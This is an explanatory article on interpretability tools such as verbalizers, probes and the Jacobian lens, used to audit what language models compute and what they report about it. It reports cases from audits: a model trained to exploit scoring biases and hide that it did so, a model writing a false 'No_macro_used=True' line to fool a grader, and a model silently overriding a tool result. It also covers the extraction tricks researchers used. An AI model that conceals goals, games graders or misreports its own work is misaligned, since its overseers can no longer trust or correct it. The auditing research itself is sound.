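Verbalizers take by far the most compute of these. The main stage of training the autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would then take about five million tokens of output, so auditors have to choose which tokens to describe.

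Probes use little enough compute to run all the time. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is exploiting a flaw in how its work is scored. But someone has to decide in advance what a probe should look for. The Jacobian lens doesn't require this, and a newer version, the J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*), shows intermediate steps more reliably than the original.

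All of these methods can mislead, but a verbalizer's mistakes may be easier to catch than those of a model answering a question. Given a text about Korean historical records, a verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention, an error anyone with the text can spot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They could only check claims about the text, though, and nobody knows whether the same patterns hold for claims about what the model was thinking, which are the ones that matter here.

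Two reasons have been given for preferring a verbalizer to a follow-up question. The first is that a model answering a follow-up question can see the whole conversation and draw new conclusions from it, while the verbalizer gets only one activation. This reason is weaker if a verbalizer can reconstruct much of the text from that activation, as the maths results suggest. The second is that the model may answer dishonestly. A verbalizer also avoids the suggestion contained in a question.

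An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. One such message mentioned vodka, and a model asked to explain itself might well have pointed to that word. But the verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian before the vodka came up, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Researchers probably wouldn't have thought to ask the model about such examples.

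#### The case for asking

The best argument for prompted reports is that anyone can get them. Most people use the leading models through an app or a paid API and can't see the models' activations. But they can copy a conversation, ask the model about its reasoning in the copy, and compare the answer with what the model does next in the original.

A report can also suggest a hypothesis to test. The Jacobian lens can list "Texas" and "capital" without showing how the model combined them, while a model can report that it found the state first and then looked up its capital. This may be false, but researchers can use it to choose which activations to change and to predict what should happen if it's true. Such reports can be useful even if many are wrong, as long as checking them takes less work than searching without them.

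Reports may improve too, since Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in Lindsey's injection tests and the larger Qwen3 models reported their preferences more accurately. But the amount of hidden reasoning is also growing, and better self-report would help only if it kept up with that growth. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

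#### The case against relying on the answer

A model may leave out steps that a user needs to know about, especially automatic ones that don't pass through the J-space. Asking for more detail can make this worse, because the model can always produce more, whether or not it is accurate.

A false report can also do more harm than no report. Someone who reads that Claude "carried the 1" may conclude that it adds the way people do and will make the same mistakes. The user would be better informed if the model said "I don't know how I added them." Fluent explanations of correct answers are especially dangerous because they give the user no reason to check.

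These problems can arise in a model with no reason to mislead anyone. They get worse if training has rewarded the model for hiding something.

### When a model could report but doesn't

A model may leave a step out of its reported reasoning because it can't access that step, or because its training or the situation favours a different answer. More training in self-report might help in the first case, but in the second it could teach the model to give a more convincing false account.

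Developers can deliberately train a model to conceal its behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been trained on invented research describing 52 biases in the systems used to score AI replies, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An honest answer to "What is your hidden goal?" would have gone against that training.

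The researchers built a verbalizer from this model and gave it to an AI agent that investigated the model by talking to it. The agent could find the cause of the behaviour without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the verbalizer's descriptions connected this with known biases in scoring systems. Some descriptions named the invented study.

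This is weaker evidence than it looks that the model had the information and withheld it. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model, so it had also learned about the invented study and may have supplied some of the details itself. A verbalizer trained at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the scoring systems. This suggests that the descriptions depend on the activations the verbalizer reads, though the training at the two layers may have differed in other ways.

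*ai safety at the frontier paper highlights march 25* describes an earlier exercise in which human teams looked for a model's hidden goal. The team that could only use the model through its ordinary interface failed. Another team, with access to the training data and more control over the replies, found the goal by starting the model's reply with a fake private note about what not to mention. The researchers also got information by having the model play other characters, which had the same knowledge but no habit of concealing it.

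Such tricks help to distinguish a model that is unable to answer from one that is unwilling. If a model denies having a hidden goal in its usual role but describes it correctly in another, it had access to the information all along. Researchers also have to try the same opening on a model without the goal, since forcing a confession can make any model invent one. If no role or opening produces the right answer, the model may be unable to give it, or the tricks may have failed.

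A model can't always report information in its activations. Ferrara's probes detected changes that the models couldn't report, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model trained with a secret trigger may be unable to state the trigger even where other tools can find it. A verbalizer might miss the trigger for the same reason.

A model can misreport what it did without anyone having planned it. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros, but it used one and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its answer. The verbalizer described this line as a trick to mislead whatever was grading the work. The verbalizer is an imperfect tool and may have misread the purpose of the line, but anyone can see that the line is false, and a model that writes it could hardly be relied on to explain it honestly.

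Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used verbalizers to look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so.

### An audit from report to causal check

Another case from the same audits shows how a report could fit into a longer investigation. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run code to solve a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to its instructions, the user couldn't see the tool's output, but the model was also supposed to report results accurately.

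Suppose an auditor opens a fresh copy of the conversation and asks the model where 491 came from, and the model replies that it had already worked out the answer before running the code. The reply raises that specific possibility, but it isn't evidence about the model's earlier computation, because anyone who can do the sum could say the same.

If the reply is true, 491 should be present in the activations before the tool returns anything, and the final answer should depend on it. The researchers reached the same hypothesis by reading the verbalizer's descriptions. They then traced the features behind the answer, much as Lindsey and colleagues had done for addition. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem and contributed more to the answer than the feature for the tool's result did. This supports the hypothesis, but tracing only estimates the effect of changing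 those features.

A direct causal test would replace the early result with one from a similar problem, such as 487, and leave the text and the tool's 492 unchanged. Each possible answer would support a different conclusion. The researchers don't describe such a test.

| Answer after the change | Likely explanation | What the auditor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 487 | The model used the number it had computed early | The account of where 491 came from was correct |
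| 492 | The change removed the early number, and the tool's result took over | The early number probably mattered, but the test doesn't show that it supplied the answer |
| 491 | The model worked the sum out again, or the change missed the relevant activations | The account has no support from this test |

As in the tests on bridge entities, a matching change to something irrelevant should leave the answer at 491.

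Even an answer of 487 would show only that the report was correct, because the model might have inferred the number from the text. To test whether the report depends on the early result, the auditor could stop the changed copy just before its final answer and ask whether the number it had before running the code was above 490. The visible sum gives 491 and the tool gives 492, so the model would have no basis for answering no unless it read the planted 487.

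None of this would show that the model meant to deceive the user. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave 491 instead of the tool's 492, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the conflict at that point and hadn't planned to hide it. One could test for concealment without access to activations by changing the instructions so that the user can see the tool's output. If the model then mentioned the conflict much more often, concealment would become a more plausible explanation. If it still didn't mention the conflict, the more likely problem would be that it relies too much on its own arithmetic, which would need different training to fix.

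### Training what the model would say

A model's flexible reasoning seems to depend on the same J-space representations as its reports. If so, researchers who change what a model *would* say about a situation should also change how it reasons there, even when it says nothing.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test of this, called counterfactual reflection training. The researchers interrupted a model in situations where they wanted it to behave ethically, asked it to reflect, and trained it to state certain ethical principles. They never trained it on how to act in those situations. When they later tested the model without interrupting it, its behaviour had measurably improved.

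Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" had begun to appear in the J-space during these uninterrupted tasks. When the researchers removed this new content, most of the improvement disappeared. Training the model's reflections had therefore changed something it uses when it acts, not just what it says when asked to reflect.

When a model reflects on an earlier situation, it uses attention to draw on the activations it stored while processing that situation. Training on the reflection can therefore change how the model computes those activations, which also influence what it does when nobody interrupts to ask for a reflection.

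This is some of the best evidence that reports and reasoning share a mechanism. But the researchers chose principles they wanted the model to follow and trained it to state them, so its reflections weren't reports of anything it had computed. Training can put the word "honest" in a model's J-space, and the word can improve the model's behaviour, even if the model's account of a particular decision is inaccurate.

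The method also makes later reports harder to use as evidence. Before training, a statement such as "I considered whether this would be honest" is at least weak evidence about the model's reasoning, but we'd expect a model trained to produce that statement to do so whether or not honesty played any part in the case. Jacobian lens readings could lose some of their value for the same reason, since the training fills the J-space with the words an auditor hopes to find there.

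It matters whether training rewards accurate reports or pleasing ones. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report random preferences, so no standard answer would have scored well. Training a model to say that it acted from good motives rewards the same kind of answer every time. A developer could reduce the damage from such training by keeping some questions and situations out of it, then checking the model's reports in those cases against its behaviour and against states planted in it.

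### Where laboratories stand

The large laboratories have moved towards methods that can help with safety soon, even without a full understanding of how a model works. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models. The team now works directly on practical problems and measures its progress with experiments.

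Anthropic's team described a similar shift on 3 December 2026. One reason Lindsey gives is that reading what a model writes may become less useful for catching problems as more of its thinking goes unwritten. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is turning out to be feasible. Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on such translation tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

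The UK's AI Security Institute is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026), published a day before Anthropic's statement, says monitoring can cover a system's actions, its outputs and any other available evidence. It warns that researchers still know little about how well many of the newer techniques work, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.
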